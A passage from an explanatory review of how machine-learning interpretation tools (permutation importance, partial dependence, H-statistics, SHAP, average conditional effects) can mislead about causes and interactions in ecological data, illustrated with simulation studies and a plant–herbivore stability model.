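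### Many models can be almost equally accurate

Even if the causal diagram is known, the data may not single out one fitted function. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all models in a chosen class whose expected error is close to that of a reference model:

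R(ε) = {f in the class : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}.

Here L is the error on one case and ε is the tolerance. The set depends on both the class and the tolerance, which the researcher has to choose.

The moss example shows how different the models in such a set can be. If the noise in plant growth has variance 1, the true function, X₁, has a mean squared error of 1. The function 0.3·X₁ + 0.7·X₂ has an error of 1.098, so it belongs to the set if the tolerance is 10%. Shuffling moisture triples the error of the true function, and shuffling moss leaves it unchanged. For the second function, shuffling moisture multiplies the error by only 1.20, while shuffling moss multiplies it by 1.80. An ecologist who had only the second function would conclude that moss mattered more than moisture.

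Models with nearly identical accuracy can differ widely in how much importance they assign to the same feature. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared ten such models and found that one feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all sufficiently accurate models in a class. They measure reliance as the ratio of a model's error after shuffling the feature to its error before. They applied this method to models that predict the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. With a tolerance of about 10%, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and from 1.77 to 3.61 for age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. These ranges do not overlap, so every accurate model in the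 class relied more on the second group to predict the scores, which examining a single model could not have shown.

Using the range to learn about the process behind the data also requires assuming that some model in the set relies on the feature as much as the true regression function does. Fisher and colleagues tested this by fitting linear models to simulated data with increasingly curved relationships. Their intervals remained reliable under moderate curvature but failed when it was strong, and larger samples generally made these failures worse. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) look instead for conclusions on which the good models agree. Such conclusions don't depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but they can still be wrong about causes if a cause is missing from the data. For example, if nobody had measured soil moisture, every accurate model of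 plant growth would rely on moss as a proxy for it.

Models in a Rashomon set can also differ in which features interact. In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on data from a function with known interactions. They describe the network as accurate, but the interaction ranking extracted from it had an AUC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. This score depends on the extraction method as well as the network, so it does not prove that the network failed to learn the interactions. They then rescaled the network's inputs to generate other models with similar accuracy. For every pair of features they examined, some of these models had an interaction above the study's threshold, even for a pair that does not interact in the true function.

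### A curve can look like an interaction

Friedman and Popescu's warning that a model can approximate a curve by combining correlated features is easy to check with a calculation. Suppose the outcome is x₁², where x₁ is the difference between a site's temperature and the average. A second feature x₂, such as evaporation, has no effect. Both are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Then

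- the variance of x₁² is 2,
- the variance of x₁x₂ is 1 + ρ²,
- the covariance of x₁² and x₁x₂ is 3ρ − ρ = 2ρ.

The share of the variance of x₁² that x₁x₂ explains is the squared correlation between them:

(2ρ)² / [2(1 + ρ²)] = 2ρ² / (1 + ρ²).

When ρ is 0.9, this is 1.62/1.81, or about 89.5%. The product has an H-statistic of 1 because both features have a mean of 0, whereas the true function has an H of 0. Mixtures of the two functions come even closer to the truth:

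| Fitted function | Share of the variance of x₁² explained | H | Prediction at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 | Prediction at x₁ = 2, x₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 100% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ½x₁² + ½x₁x₂ | 97.4% | 0.49 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 89.5% | 1 | 4 | −4 |

The equal mixture loses less than 3% of the variance but has an H of 0.49, which many ecologists would interpret as a substantial interaction. Held-out accuracy barely separates the functions because they agree where x₁ and x₂ are equal and differ most where the features have opposite signs (last two columns). With a correlation of 0.9, test data would practically never include a site with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2. An experimenter who could set the two features independently would find the right function quickly.

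The calculation shows that the functions are nearly equivalent, but a learning algorithm will not necessarily choose the product. The true function still predicts best, so a flexible algorithm with plenty of precise data should come close to it. The algorithm is more likely to choose the product when data are few or noisy, or when x₁ is measured with error. By the same formula, if the true function were x₁x₂, a model containing only x₁² would explain 89.5% of its variance and have an H of 0, so a real interaction could go unnoticed.

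### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Partial dependence can nevertheless estimate a causal effect under certain conditions. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is the same as the one for backdoor adjustment. Let S be the feature of interest and C all the other features in the model. The partial dependence of a fitted function F is

PD(s) = E_C[F(s, C)],

where the average is over the observed distribution of C. If C satisfies the backdoor criterion, the causal effect is

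E[Y | do(S = s)] = E_C[E(Y | S = s, C)].

The two are equal if F(s, C) is the true mean outcome for those feature values.

All the other features in the model must together satisfy the backdoor criterion. In the savanna diagram, a model of tree cover that uses only grazing and rainfall satisfies it for grazing. Adding fire or the number of bird species would violate it, even if it made the model more accurate. The same model does not give the total effect of rainfall, because part of that effect passes through grazing. So usually only some of a model's partial dependence curves could be total causal effects.

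The regression must also be correct wherever the calculation uses it, including at combinations of features that rarely occur together. Apley's neural networks predicted almost perfectly on held-out data but had misleading partial dependence curves, so accuracy alone cannot confirm this condition. If a combination never occurs, collecting more data cannot reveal its outcome. Causal inference therefore requires positivity, which means that every kind of site must have some chance of being treated and some chance of being left untreated. For a treatment that is either present or absent, Fisher and colleagues write this as 0 < P(T = 1 | C = c) < 1. If all wet savannas were grazed, for example, any estimate of their tree cover without grazing would be an extrapolation.

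Zhao and Hastie applied their result to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every backdoor path. Partial dependence for both a random forest and boosted trees suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 in the data's units, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie do not treat it as established that pollution causes the drop, since it could come from confounding that the features do not capture.

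Zhao and Hastie's analysis of house prices and distance from a city's employment centres shows why the choice of features matters. Prices were higher further out, but a random forest that also included crime and other local conditions predicted lower prices further out. They interpret the first pattern as the total effect of distance, including its effect through crime, and the second as a direct effect with local conditions held fixed. The second interpretation also requires that no unmeasured variable affects both local conditions and prices.

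Permutation importance has a causal interpretation under similar conditions, but Fisher and colleagues show that, for the true regression function, it depends on how common the treatment is as well as on the size of its effect. Suppose a fence that keeps out herbivores adds 2 units of plant biomass to every plot, and the remaining variation has variance 1. If half of the plots have fences, shuffling the fence variable triples the mean squared error. If 5% have them, shuffling raises it by only 38%. Fencing could therefore rank low in a survey with few fenced plots, even though each fence has the same effect.

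### Causal interaction and effect modification

An ecologist who finds that grazing reduces tree cover more on dark soils than on pale ones has learned where grazing does the most damage. It does not follow that darkening the soil would make grazing more damaging. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates these two ideas. Let Y(e) be the outcome if somebody sets a first factor E to e, and let Y(e, q) be the outcome if somebody also sets a second factor Q to q. With two levels of each factor, Q modifies the effect of E if

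E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Q = 1] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Q = 0].

There is a causal interaction if

E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] ≠ E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)].

Effect modification means that the effect of one intervention differs between existing groups, whereas causal interaction involves interventions on two factors. In VanderWeele's example, a randomised trial tests a blood pressure drug whose effect depends on a gene. If the gene is associated with hair colour, the drug's effect will differ between people with different hair colours, but dyeing their hair would not change that effect.

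Two causes can also interact without the interaction appearing in observational data. In a numerical example by VanderWeele, a weight-loss drug lowers children's weight by 12 units if everyone is made to exercise and by 7 units if nobody exercises, so the two interventions interact. However, when children choose whether to exercise, the drug lowers weight by 10 units both among those who do and among those who do not. Sugar intake affects both exercise and the drug's effect, which hides the interaction. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation could make a strong interaction look weak.

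To estimate a causal interaction, researchers need to account for confounding of both factors' effects. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, note that researchers often neglect this even when they are careful about confounding of a single effect. Suppose ecologists fence randomly chosen plots across a region and find that fences increase plant biomass more where soils are wet. Randomising the fences supports causal claims about the effect of fencing in wet and in dry places. To claim that watering would increase the effect of a fence, the ecologists must also either adjust for whatever affects both moisture and biomass or randomise watering.

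These requirements also apply to black-box models. If the remaining features satisfy the backdoor criterion for a pair of factors, and the other conditions hold for that pair, joint partial dependence shows the average outcome of setting both factors to given values, and a departure from additivity is a causal interaction. If the features remove confounding for only one factor, the departure may be only effect modification.

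Causal interactions, like model interactions, depend on the scale used to measure effects. VanderWeele and Knol explain that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. In their data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.50% with both. The interaction was positive on the additive scale, where the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by about 3 percentage points, and negative on the multiplicative scale, where the risk ratio for both exposures was 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios.

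VanderWeele adds that a causal interaction need not correspond to a biological one. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) likewise describes epidemiology as able to study how causes depend on each other, but not the underlying biological mechanisms directly. In ecology, a factorial experiment could show that grazing and drought interact without showing whether the cause is root damage, soil compaction or a change in which plants compete.

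### Philosophers on whether predictive models explain

Philosophers of science disagree about whether people can get explanations from models they cannot follow. Buijsman reports that López-Rubio and Ratti, for example, argue that molecular biologists who want the best predictive performance must give up complete mechanistic explanations.

Emily Sullivan argued in 2019 that link uncertainty limits understanding more than a model's complexity does. Link uncertainty is high when little scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. On this view, a random forest that predicts tree cover could support understanding if experiments and field studies had already shown that the relationships it uses are real. Without that evidence, neither the model's accuracy nor a clear description of its decision trees would be enough.

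Räz and Beisbart criticised this position at length, and Buijsman agrees with them. He also objects that low link uncertainty does not by itself produce a new causal explanation. For example, he examines a neural network that predicts how matter is distributed in the universe. Its predictions differ by less than 1% from those of the physical simulations that supplied its training data. The network is much faster than the simulations, but a cosmologist who wants to know why matter has this distribution still needs the physics in them. Buijsman's objection is convincing where an established theory supplies the explanation, but predictive models could still suggest relationships that nobody had thought to test.

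Buijsman is more optimistic about models built for causal inference, such as double machine learning. This method uses one model to predict the treatment from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from them, then tests whether the two models' errors are related. When Dillon and colleagues applied it to advertising in their simulation, they correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The researcher still has to specify the confounders, so the method needs a causal diagram.

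Buijsman also claims that standard predictive models cannot estimate causal effects correctly, which seems to contradict Zhao and Hastie. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates the ideal regression function, for which Zhao and Hastie's equality holds, from an estimate of it. Most algorithms simplify their models to predict better, which can shrink or redistribute the estimated effects. Double machine learning reduces this bias.

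Buijsman describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, but it was a mediator, because asthma led to intensive care. The model may therefore have been right about the effect of asthma under the hospitals' existing policy, but it would have been dangerously wrong about what would happen if they stopped giving these patients special care.

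Timo Freiesleben and colleagues argue that researchers can use interpretation tools for the more limited purpose of learning about the joint probability distribution of the data, if they choose a tool suited to the question and quantify its uncertainty. This would justify calling moss a good indicator of plant growth in the region sampled. Deciding whether to plant or remove moss would also require causal assumptions, because causal diagrams that give moss different effects can imply the same distribution.

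## Tests on simulated data with known causes

In field data, nobody knows the true causes for certain, so an ecologist cannot check whether a highly ranked feature affects the outcome. Simulated data make this check possible. A researcher writes a formula for how each cause affects the outcome, uses it to generate observations, trains a model on them, and compares the output of the interpretation tools with the formula.

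An early ecological test of this kind, *Testing the ability of species distribution models to infer variable importance*, used simulated species and three types of model, including boosted trees. In the simplest case, one feature influenced where the species lived and another did not. Even then, shuffling the features did not reliably distinguish the two when the models had fewer than about 8 to 64 training records of the species, or when the species occupied more than half of the area. Later tests used larger samples and added features that correlate with the true causes.

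### Species richness with two spurious features

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Study becomes insight*, simulated the number of species at 64,620 points on an imaginary world map. Temperature peaked near the equator, rainfall peaked in the centre of the map, and fires were most frequent in warm places with moderate rainfall. Species richness followed the formula

richness = 100 × [0.6·f₁(temperature) + 0.3·f₂(rainfall) + 0.1·f₃(fire frequency)],

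where each f is a curve scaled to run from 0 to 1, plus random noise. Richness was highest at intermediate temperatures, rose with rainfall until it levelled off, and fell as fires became more frequent. The data also contained two spurious features, meaning features that correlate with the outcome but have no effect on it. One increased from west to east, and the other was partly correlated with the three causes.

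Yu and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on samples of 100 to 5,500 points, with 100 random samples of each size. They then compared four importance measures with the weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result with the spurious features | Result without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | How much a forest's splits on the feature reduce variation in the outcome | Correct order of the three causes, but considerable importance for the spurious features | Among the two most reliable |
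| Permutation importance | How much the error rises after shuffling the feature | Wrong order | Much better |
| Conditional permutation importance | The same, but shuffling only within parts of the data | Correct order, with temperature exaggerated and large differences between samples | Temperature still exaggerated |
| Split importance | How often boosted trees split on the feature | Correct order and slightly the best overall, but considerable importance for the spurious features | Among the two most reliable |

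No measure consistently recovered the weights while the spurious features were in the models. The weights are also a debatable target for measures based on shuffling. If a model were perfect and its features independent, shuffling a feature would raise the squared error in proportion to the square of its weight. If the three curves also had equal variance, the correct shares would be 78%, 20% and 2%, so some of the apparent exaggeration of temperature's importance could come from how the measure is defined.

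Yu and colleagues also tested whether partial dependence and accumulated local effects recovered the three curves. They scored each recovered curve with Kendall's tau, which compares how two curves order every pair of points. The score is 1 if the orders always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It does not measure the size of an effect, so a curve with the right shape but half the true height would still score 1. Removing the spurious features raised the score for partial dependence from 0.5 to 0.8 for temperature, from 0.7 to 0.9 for rainfall, and from 0 to 0.8 for fire. With the spurious features present, the fire curve gave no useful indication of where richness rose or fell.

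Larger samples made the importance scores less variable but not consistently more accurate, and they hardly improved the curves. Once the spurious features were removed, the curves improved with sample size, up to about 2,000 points. One would expect this pattern if the errors came mainly from correlations built into the simulation, since these are just as strong in a large sample.

Yu and colleagues recommend using only features with clear causal effects when the aim is ecological inference. They could follow this advice because they wrote the formula that generated their data, but an ecologist with field data would already need to know much of what the analysis is meant to find out. Fire in their simulation also depends on temperature and rainfall. If fire is therefore a mediator, a model that includes it cannot show the total effects of temperature and rainfall.

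*FACT* (2022) used simulations to count how often a feature with no effect, but correlated with a strong cause, ranked above a different feature that did affect the outcome. Conditional permutation importance made this error less often than ordinary permutation or impurity-based importance, but did not eliminate it. The paper's proposed significance test kept the error under control in all three cases studied.

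### Average conditional effects

Importance scores show how much a model relies on a feature, but not how much the outcome would change per unit of it. Arif and MacNeil had used a simulation to argue that predictive models are unsuitable for causal inference. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, examined the same question with a measure of effect size, the average conditional effect (ACE):

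ACEₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂F(xᵢ)/∂xₖ.

To calculate the ACE of feature k, the analyst adds a small amount to that feature in each row, divides the change in the prediction by that amount, and averages over all n rows. If the fitted function is 2x₁ + 3x₂, the ACEs are 2 and 3, the same as the regression coefficients. This lets researchers compare a forest or a neural network directly with a linear regression.

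Like partial dependence, an ACE can hide an interaction. For the predator–prey function x₁ × x₂, the ACE of predators is the mean prey density, so it is 0 if that mean is 0. An ACE also depends on where the data lie. In one of Pichler and Hartig's examples, a feature has a slope of 2 below a threshold and no effect above it, and most observations lie below the threshold. The ACE averages over both parts, so it doesn't show the threshold. The ordinary ACE was 1.95, and giving sparse parts of the range more weight lowered it to 1.48, which matched the linear regression.

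An ACE can count as a causal effect only under the same conditions as partial dependence. Pichler and Hartig designed their main simulations to test one of these conditions, that the model has learned the correct function.

### Leakage between correlated features

In these simulations the outcome was x₁ + x₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and three other features had no effect. Pichler and Hartig trained each type of model on 1,000 observations, first with independent features and then with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. The correct ACE of x₂ was 0 in both cases.

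Even with independent features, random forests underestimated the true effects. Boosted trees and the elastic net, a penalised regression, did too, but less. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, these three models attributed part of the effect of x₁ to x₂. This error, which Pichler and Hartig call "causal spillover", was strongest in random forests, followed by the elastic net and then boosted trees. A neural network with three hidden layers and no regularisation (no extra constraint to prevent overfitting) was almost unbiased.

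Random forests leak because the algorithm considers only some of the features at each split. If it considers two of the five features, chosen at random, the true cause x₁ is unavailable at 60% of splits, and x₂ is available as a substitute at half of those. Neural networks leak in a similar way if they use dropout, a common form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With a dropout rate of 30%, the network had biases similar to those of random forests. Even without regularisation, the network could not separate the features when their correlation was 0.99, although ordinary regression could.

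Held-out accuracy is a poor indicator of leakage. If a model of this outcome gave x₁ an effect of 0.7 and x₂ an effect of 0.3, instead of 1 and 0, it would still explain 94.8% of the variance, down from 95.7%. Pichler and Hartig found that boosting and neural networks needed many more training steps to separate strongly correlated features than to predict reasonably well. In one boosted model made of linear regressions, the stronger of two correlated causes first absorbed the effect of the weaker one, and hundreds of small corrections could then restore both effects. Ecologists usually stop training when held-out error stops improving, which may be before the effects have separated.

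Corrections of this kind depend on having enough data, so Pichler and Hartig also simulated 100 weakly correlated features with only 50, 100 or 600 observations. They tried 1,000 random combinations of settings for each type of model and recorded the error in the predictions and in the estimate of one known effect. The best settings for prediction differed from the best settings for estimating the effect. In random forests, for example, the number of features considered at each split affected the two errors differently, and considering more features reduced the bias in the estimated effect.

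This difference matters because ecologists don't know the true effects, so they can tune a model only for prediction. Pichler and Hartig consider the loss acceptable, since settings chosen for prediction also gave fairly good effect estimates, and choosing the right features mattered much more. Their models were also good at recognising features with no effect when there were too few observations to fit an ordinary regression. But all the effects in this test were linear, which they acknowledge favoured the elastic net.

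### Predictions after conditions change

Pichler and Hartig next compared models with different features in a simulated study of lung cancer. Smoking and diet affected the risk of cancer, and unobserved financial constraints affected both smoking and diet. Lung volume was a collider, so including it would bias the estimated effect of smoking. One set of models used all three observed features, and another, causally restricted set used only smoking and diet, which were enough to block the confounding by financial constraints.

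The full models predicted slightly better than the restricted models in a second observational study, where the features were related in the same way as in the training data. The researchers then simulated a clinical trial in which patients received financial support and treatment for their lung volume. These interventions broke the correlations found in the training data, and the restricted models now predicted better. A researcher who chose a model using held-out data from the original population would have chosen the wrong one for the trial.

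Even with the restriction, boosted trees and neural networks estimated the causal effects better than random forests, in which effects leaked between smoking and diet. Among the full models, however, random forests had the lowest error in the trial. Pichler and Hartig think the bias from leakage probably offset the bias from the collider by chance. A model can therefore predict well after an intervention even if its estimated effects are wrong, so a single successful forecast is weak evidence that it has learned the causes.

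### Mediators and effects of the outcome

In the lung cancer example one unsuitable feature distorted an effect. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, studied a larger set of linked variables to see whether interpretation tools would at least identify those related to the outcome. He generated 10,000 observations of nine variables from linear equations, with the following causal diagram:

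```
C → X ← A          X → D → Y
A → K → Y          X → F
D → G              Y → H
```

Raising X by one unit lowers D by two, which raises the outcome, Y, by two. X therefore has a substantial effect on Y, and its correlation with Y is 0.92. H is an effect of Y and correlates with it almost perfectly.

Vowels trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with different sets of features. He used coefficients for the regression, SHAP values for the neural network, and both SHAP and impurity-based importance for the forest. The main features that stood out were:

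| Features left out | Linear regression and neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | H, K and D | H only |
| H | K and D | C and D |
| H and D | X and G | G |
| H, D and G | X and K | No clear relation to the diagram |

X appeared unimportant in the regression and the neural network until Vowels removed D, because X affects Y only through D, just as shrubs had their whole effect through moisture in the earthworm example. The random forest's results were harder to explain. For instance, when Vowels left out H, the random forest ranked C highly even though C affects Y only through X and D.

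The tools did work on a simpler data set, in which eight independent features had equal effects on the outcome. All three models gave the features about equal importance. The failures thus came from the links among the features combined with the type of model. Vowels used the default settings for the forest, so other settings might have reduced its errors, but none could make X useful for prediction when D was known exactly.

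Vowels recommends finding variables related to an outcome by measuring each one's association with it separately, and using causal discovery algorithms to suggest a diagram. On his data, one such algorithm recovered most of the links but left some without a direction and connected F to A instead of X. The test favoured the algorithm, which assumed linearity, because the equations were linear.

### Thousands of features and spatial patterns

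Ecological data sets now often contain more features than observations, for example when they include genetic markers. In *Interpretable and Predictive Models Based on High‐Dimensional Data in Ecology and Evolution*, Jahner, Buerkle and colleagues (2026) simulated 36 situations with 50 to 500 observations and 100 to 100,000 features, only ten of which affected the outcome in each case. They compared random forests with eight penalised regression methods, some of which set most coefficients to exactly zero.

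In one data set with 150 observations and 10,000 features, the random forest identified all ten causes, but it also gave nonzero importance to about 88% of the other features, producing roughly 8,800 false positives. A version of the LASSO, a penalised regression, found nine causes and about 30 false positives. The LASSO's predictions explained 75% of the variance in new data, compared with 33% for the forest. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the forest because the true effects were linear, as the LASSO assumes, and because an ecologist would normally look only at the highest-ranked features instead of all those with nonzero importance.

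Many of the false positives in such data arise by chance, unlike those in Yu and colleagues' simulation. With 150 observations, about 20 of 10,000 features unrelated to the outcome would correlate with it, positively or negatively, at a strength above 0.25. Chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, and Jahner and colleagues accordingly found that predictions approached the best possible accuracy with more observations, stronger effects and fewer features. They still conclude that many realistic sampling schemes in ecology will not allow researchers to select causes accurately, even though they left confounding out of their simulations to create a best case.

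Spatial data pose another problem. If an unmeasured cause varies smoothly across a map, a model can use any feature with a similar pattern as a substitute for it. *Interpreting random forests and navigating illusions of importance in spatial data* (Dumelle, 2026) compared random forests with and without an adjustment for spatial dependence, using simulated data and 1,061 North American river catchments. The adjustment could improve predictions, and it shifted importance towards features with more meaningful relationships to the outcome. The true causes are unknown for the real catchments, so deciding which relationships are meaningful there requires ecological judgement.

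### How the simulated process affects the verdict

The formula a researcher uses to simulate the data partly determines which method does best. Linear effects, for example, favour linear regression and the LASSO. The correlation between features also matters. Yu and colleagues found partial dependence more accurate than accumulated local effects, whereas Apley found the opposite. Apley's two features were so strongly correlated that partial dependence had to use many implausible combinations of their values, while Yu and colleagues' features were only partly correlated. Yu and colleagues also judged the curves by the order of points along them, and Apley by how close they came to the true values. An ecologist choosing between the two tools should therefore check how strongly the features in their own data are correlated.

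A single counterexample from a simulation can refute a general claim about a tool. For example, leakage in random forests disproves the claim that a feature with a clear effect in an accurate model must have one in the world. Success is harder to generalise, because a tool that recovers ten causes from a simple formula might fail in a lake where an important cause is unmeasured, and the simulation doesn't show how common such lakes are. Researchers can make a simulation more realistic by copying the sample size and correlations of a real data set, but they still have to invent how the causes act, which is what they want to learn.

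Most of these formulas also contain no ecological processes. Yu and colleagues' simulation, for example, does not model plant growth or competition, so even a tool that recovered the rainfall curve perfectly would not have identified a mechanism.

### Tests that included interactions

Yu and colleagues, Vowels, and Jahner and colleagues all simulated additive effects, so their results don't show whether the tools can detect a true interaction. Yu and colleagues fitted smooth three-dimensional surfaces to a forest's predictions for pairs of features and described the surfaces as showing interactive effects. But their formula adds the effects of temperature, rainfall and fire, so the true process has no interactions. The surface fitted with 5,500 observations showed fire having almost no effect on richness in cold places, while the one fitted with 1,000 showed richness increasing with fire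 there, although fire always reduces richness in the formula. The difference arose because there were few data from that part of the range.

Such a surface is a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates a complicated one. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of replacing a forest with a simpler model or a set of rules, using 11 simulated settings and 67 other data sets. They found that a surrogate can make similar predictions to a forest from different features, so similar predictions are not enough to explain the forest. Their simulations included interactions, but they scored the methods on which features the surrogates used, so a method could score well without representing an interaction correctly.

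Pichler and Hartig tested an interaction in a supplement to their study. The outcome was x₁ + x₅ + x₁x₂ plus noise, and they extended the ACE to measure how much the effect of one feature changes with another:

ACEₘₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂²F(xᵢ)/∂xₘ∂xₖ.

For the product x₁x₂, this measure equals 1 regardless of the features' means, whereas H² depends on them. Among the machine learning methods, neural networks without dropout estimated the interaction with the least bias. Correlation between x₁ and x₂ worsened the estimates, and increasing the sample from 1,000 to 5,000 observations improved them. Linear regression was unbiased, but its inputs included every possible product of two features, whereas the other models had to learn the interaction from the data. The test measured bias only for the pair that truly interacted, so it does not show how often the models would produce false interactions.

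*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* applied the H-statistic to a random forest fitted to 1,000 observations simulated from a standard test formula in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. H identified this pair but also gave high scores to many pairs of irrelevant features. Removing the denominator from H eliminated most of these errors. When x₄ and x₅ were correlated, however, even this version showed a moderate interaction between them, although their effects in the formula are additive. H's success on this formula also varied with the fitted model, since it missed the true pair for the boosted model in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, which was trained on the same type of data.

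SHAP has also given mixed results. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) tested whether the ten highest-ranked interactions for an individual case included all the true ones. In simulations with 1,000 observations, two other measures for random forests succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, while TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree ensembles, succeeded between 0% and 15% of the time, depending on the noise and the type of interaction. Gao and Sun got a much better result for SHAP on an easier task. They ranked pairs of features over a whole data set and gave credit for finding some of the true ones. A tool may therefore be useful for finding interactions across a data set but unreliable for explaining a particular site.

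### Environmental effects that differ between plants

Among these studies, the most detailed ecological test of interactions concerns pollination. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues, 2026) uses graph neural networks, which are designed for data about connections, to predict which insects visit which flowers. It tests whether interpretation tools can detect environmental features that increase visits to some plants and reduce visits to others.

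The researchers compared four tools. The simplest averages the slope of the prediction with respect to a feature, much like an ACE. Two others also multiply slopes, one by the feature's value and the other, integrated gradients, by the feature's distance from a baseline. The fourth is a version of SHAP for neural networks. The researchers simulated 30 data sets for each situation and checked whether the tools gave each effect the right sign. They also used the AUC to measure how well the size of the scores separated real effects from noise. The table gives the range across the four tools in four of the situations.

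| Simulated situation | Positive effects with correct sign | Negative effects with correct sign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature has one effect | 100% | 0–100% | 0.88–1.00 |
| Effects can reverse between two groups | 47–60% | 43–84% | 0.27–0.73 |
| Effects vary among 83 groups of plants | 61–70% | 37–70% | 0.50–0.56 |
| The same, with more noise features | 59–65% | 39–75% | 0.45–0.51 |

When each feature had only one effect, every tool separated the real effects from noise well, but only the average slope gave negative effects the right sign. Multiplying a slope by a feature's value makes the sign of the score depend on both, so a feature that reduces visits can get a positive score. Anakok and colleagues therefore suggest using the average slope for the direction of an effect and another tool for its importance.

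This combination did not work reliably once the effects differed between groups, and the results depended on the details of the simulation. In a version that imitated how volunteers record pollinators, integrated gradients still had an AUC of 0.94 with two groups, but it gave only 21% of negative effects the right sign. With 83 groups, no tool was much better than guessing at identifying the real effects.

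The real data resemble this hardest case. They come from Spipoll, a French citizen science programme in which volunteers photograph the insects that visit a flower over 20 minutes. Anakok and colleagues analysed 26,267 of these sessions, covering 306 types of insect and 83 genera of plants. They kept only 17 of the 44 land-use features to reduce noise. They then trained one set of models as usual and another that corrected for the volunteers' experience.

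The feature rankings from the corrected and uncorrected models correlated at 0.73 overall, but at only 0.21 among the 100 features that the uncorrected models ranked highest. Green urban areas appeared to increase the number of connections between plants and insects in the uncorrected models and to reduce it in the corrected ones. Experienced volunteers may record more insects or choose different places, so the apparent increase could be a sampling effect. The reversal could also be an error. The researchers used the average slope to determine the direction of effects, and in the simulations with 83 groups it gave about three in ten effects the wrong sign.

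## Explaining a plant–herbivore simulation with a random forest

Simon and colleagues trained their random forests on a simulation that, unlike the formulas in most of these tests, contains ecological processes. Plants germinate, mature and set seed while an insect feeds on them. The researchers knew every equation, but it is hard to predict from the equations which populations will stabilize and which will keep oscillating. They used the forests to find out, then tried to explain the answer in ecological terms.

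### The simulated plants and insects

The simulation tracks the densities of seeds, seedlings, adult plants and one herbivorous insect. The insect can eat seedlings and adults but not seeds. Crowding slows germination and maturation and reduces seed production. If the insect eats only adults, the density of plants it removes per unit of time is

a·A·N / (1 + a·h·A),

where A is the density of adult plants, N the density of insects, a the attack rate and h the handling time, which is the time an insect spends on each unit of food. Because of the handling time, each insect's consumption levels off when plants are abundant.

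Simon and colleagues varied five rates, which later became the features of the forest:

| Rate | Range |
|---|---|
| Seed production per adult | 0.2 to 4.0 |
| Germination | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| Maturation of seedlings into adults | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| Attack rate on adults | 0 to 2 |
| Attack rate on seedlings | 0 to 2 |

They based the ranges of the first three rates on a public database with nearly 1,200 records from 107 species of plants with three life stages. The rates were not correlated with each other in the database, so the researchers tried every combination of the values they chose. Repeating this for several handling times and strengths of crowding took nearly 5.5 million runs.

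The outcome was the stability of the equilibrium, at which all four densities stay constant. The equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. *Population Structure Plays a Key Role in Community Stability* (Giménez-Romero, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test. Near the equilibrium, a disturbance changes over time as a sum of terms proportional to e^(λt), where the values of λ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of the effects that a small change in each density has on the growth of every other. The disturbance dies out if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and grows if any has a positive one. Simon and colleagues recorded the largest real part for each run. In their simulation, a positive value meant persistent oscillations.

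### From importance scores to threshold plots

The forest predicted with an AUC of 0.998 whether a run was stable. This was easier than predicting field data because the simulation has no random noise and the held-out runs came from the same dense grid of rates as the training runs.

Rates with high importance also tended to have high H-statistics, so much of their influence depended on the other rates. Individual conditional expectation curves confirmed this by showing that the effect of a rate varied widely between runs. Its partial dependence curve averaged over that variation.

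To get beyond the conclusion that everything depends on context, Simon and colleagues divided the runs by how strongly the insect attacked each plant stage and trained new forests on the subsets. Germination and maturation were the most consistently important and interactive of the three plant rates, so the team used them as the axes of two-way partial dependence plots. When the insect ate only adults, lowering either rate made stability more likely.

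In these plots the change from stable to unstable looked gradual. The researchers then made what they call a threshold plot, which shows the boundary between stable and unstable runs separately for each level of seed production. The change had looked gradual because the earlier plots averaged over boundaries in different places. With more seed production, the system stayed stable at higher rates of germination and maturation. This was surprising because in classic predator–prey models a more productive food supply usually destabilises the system.

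### Three quantities that predict stability

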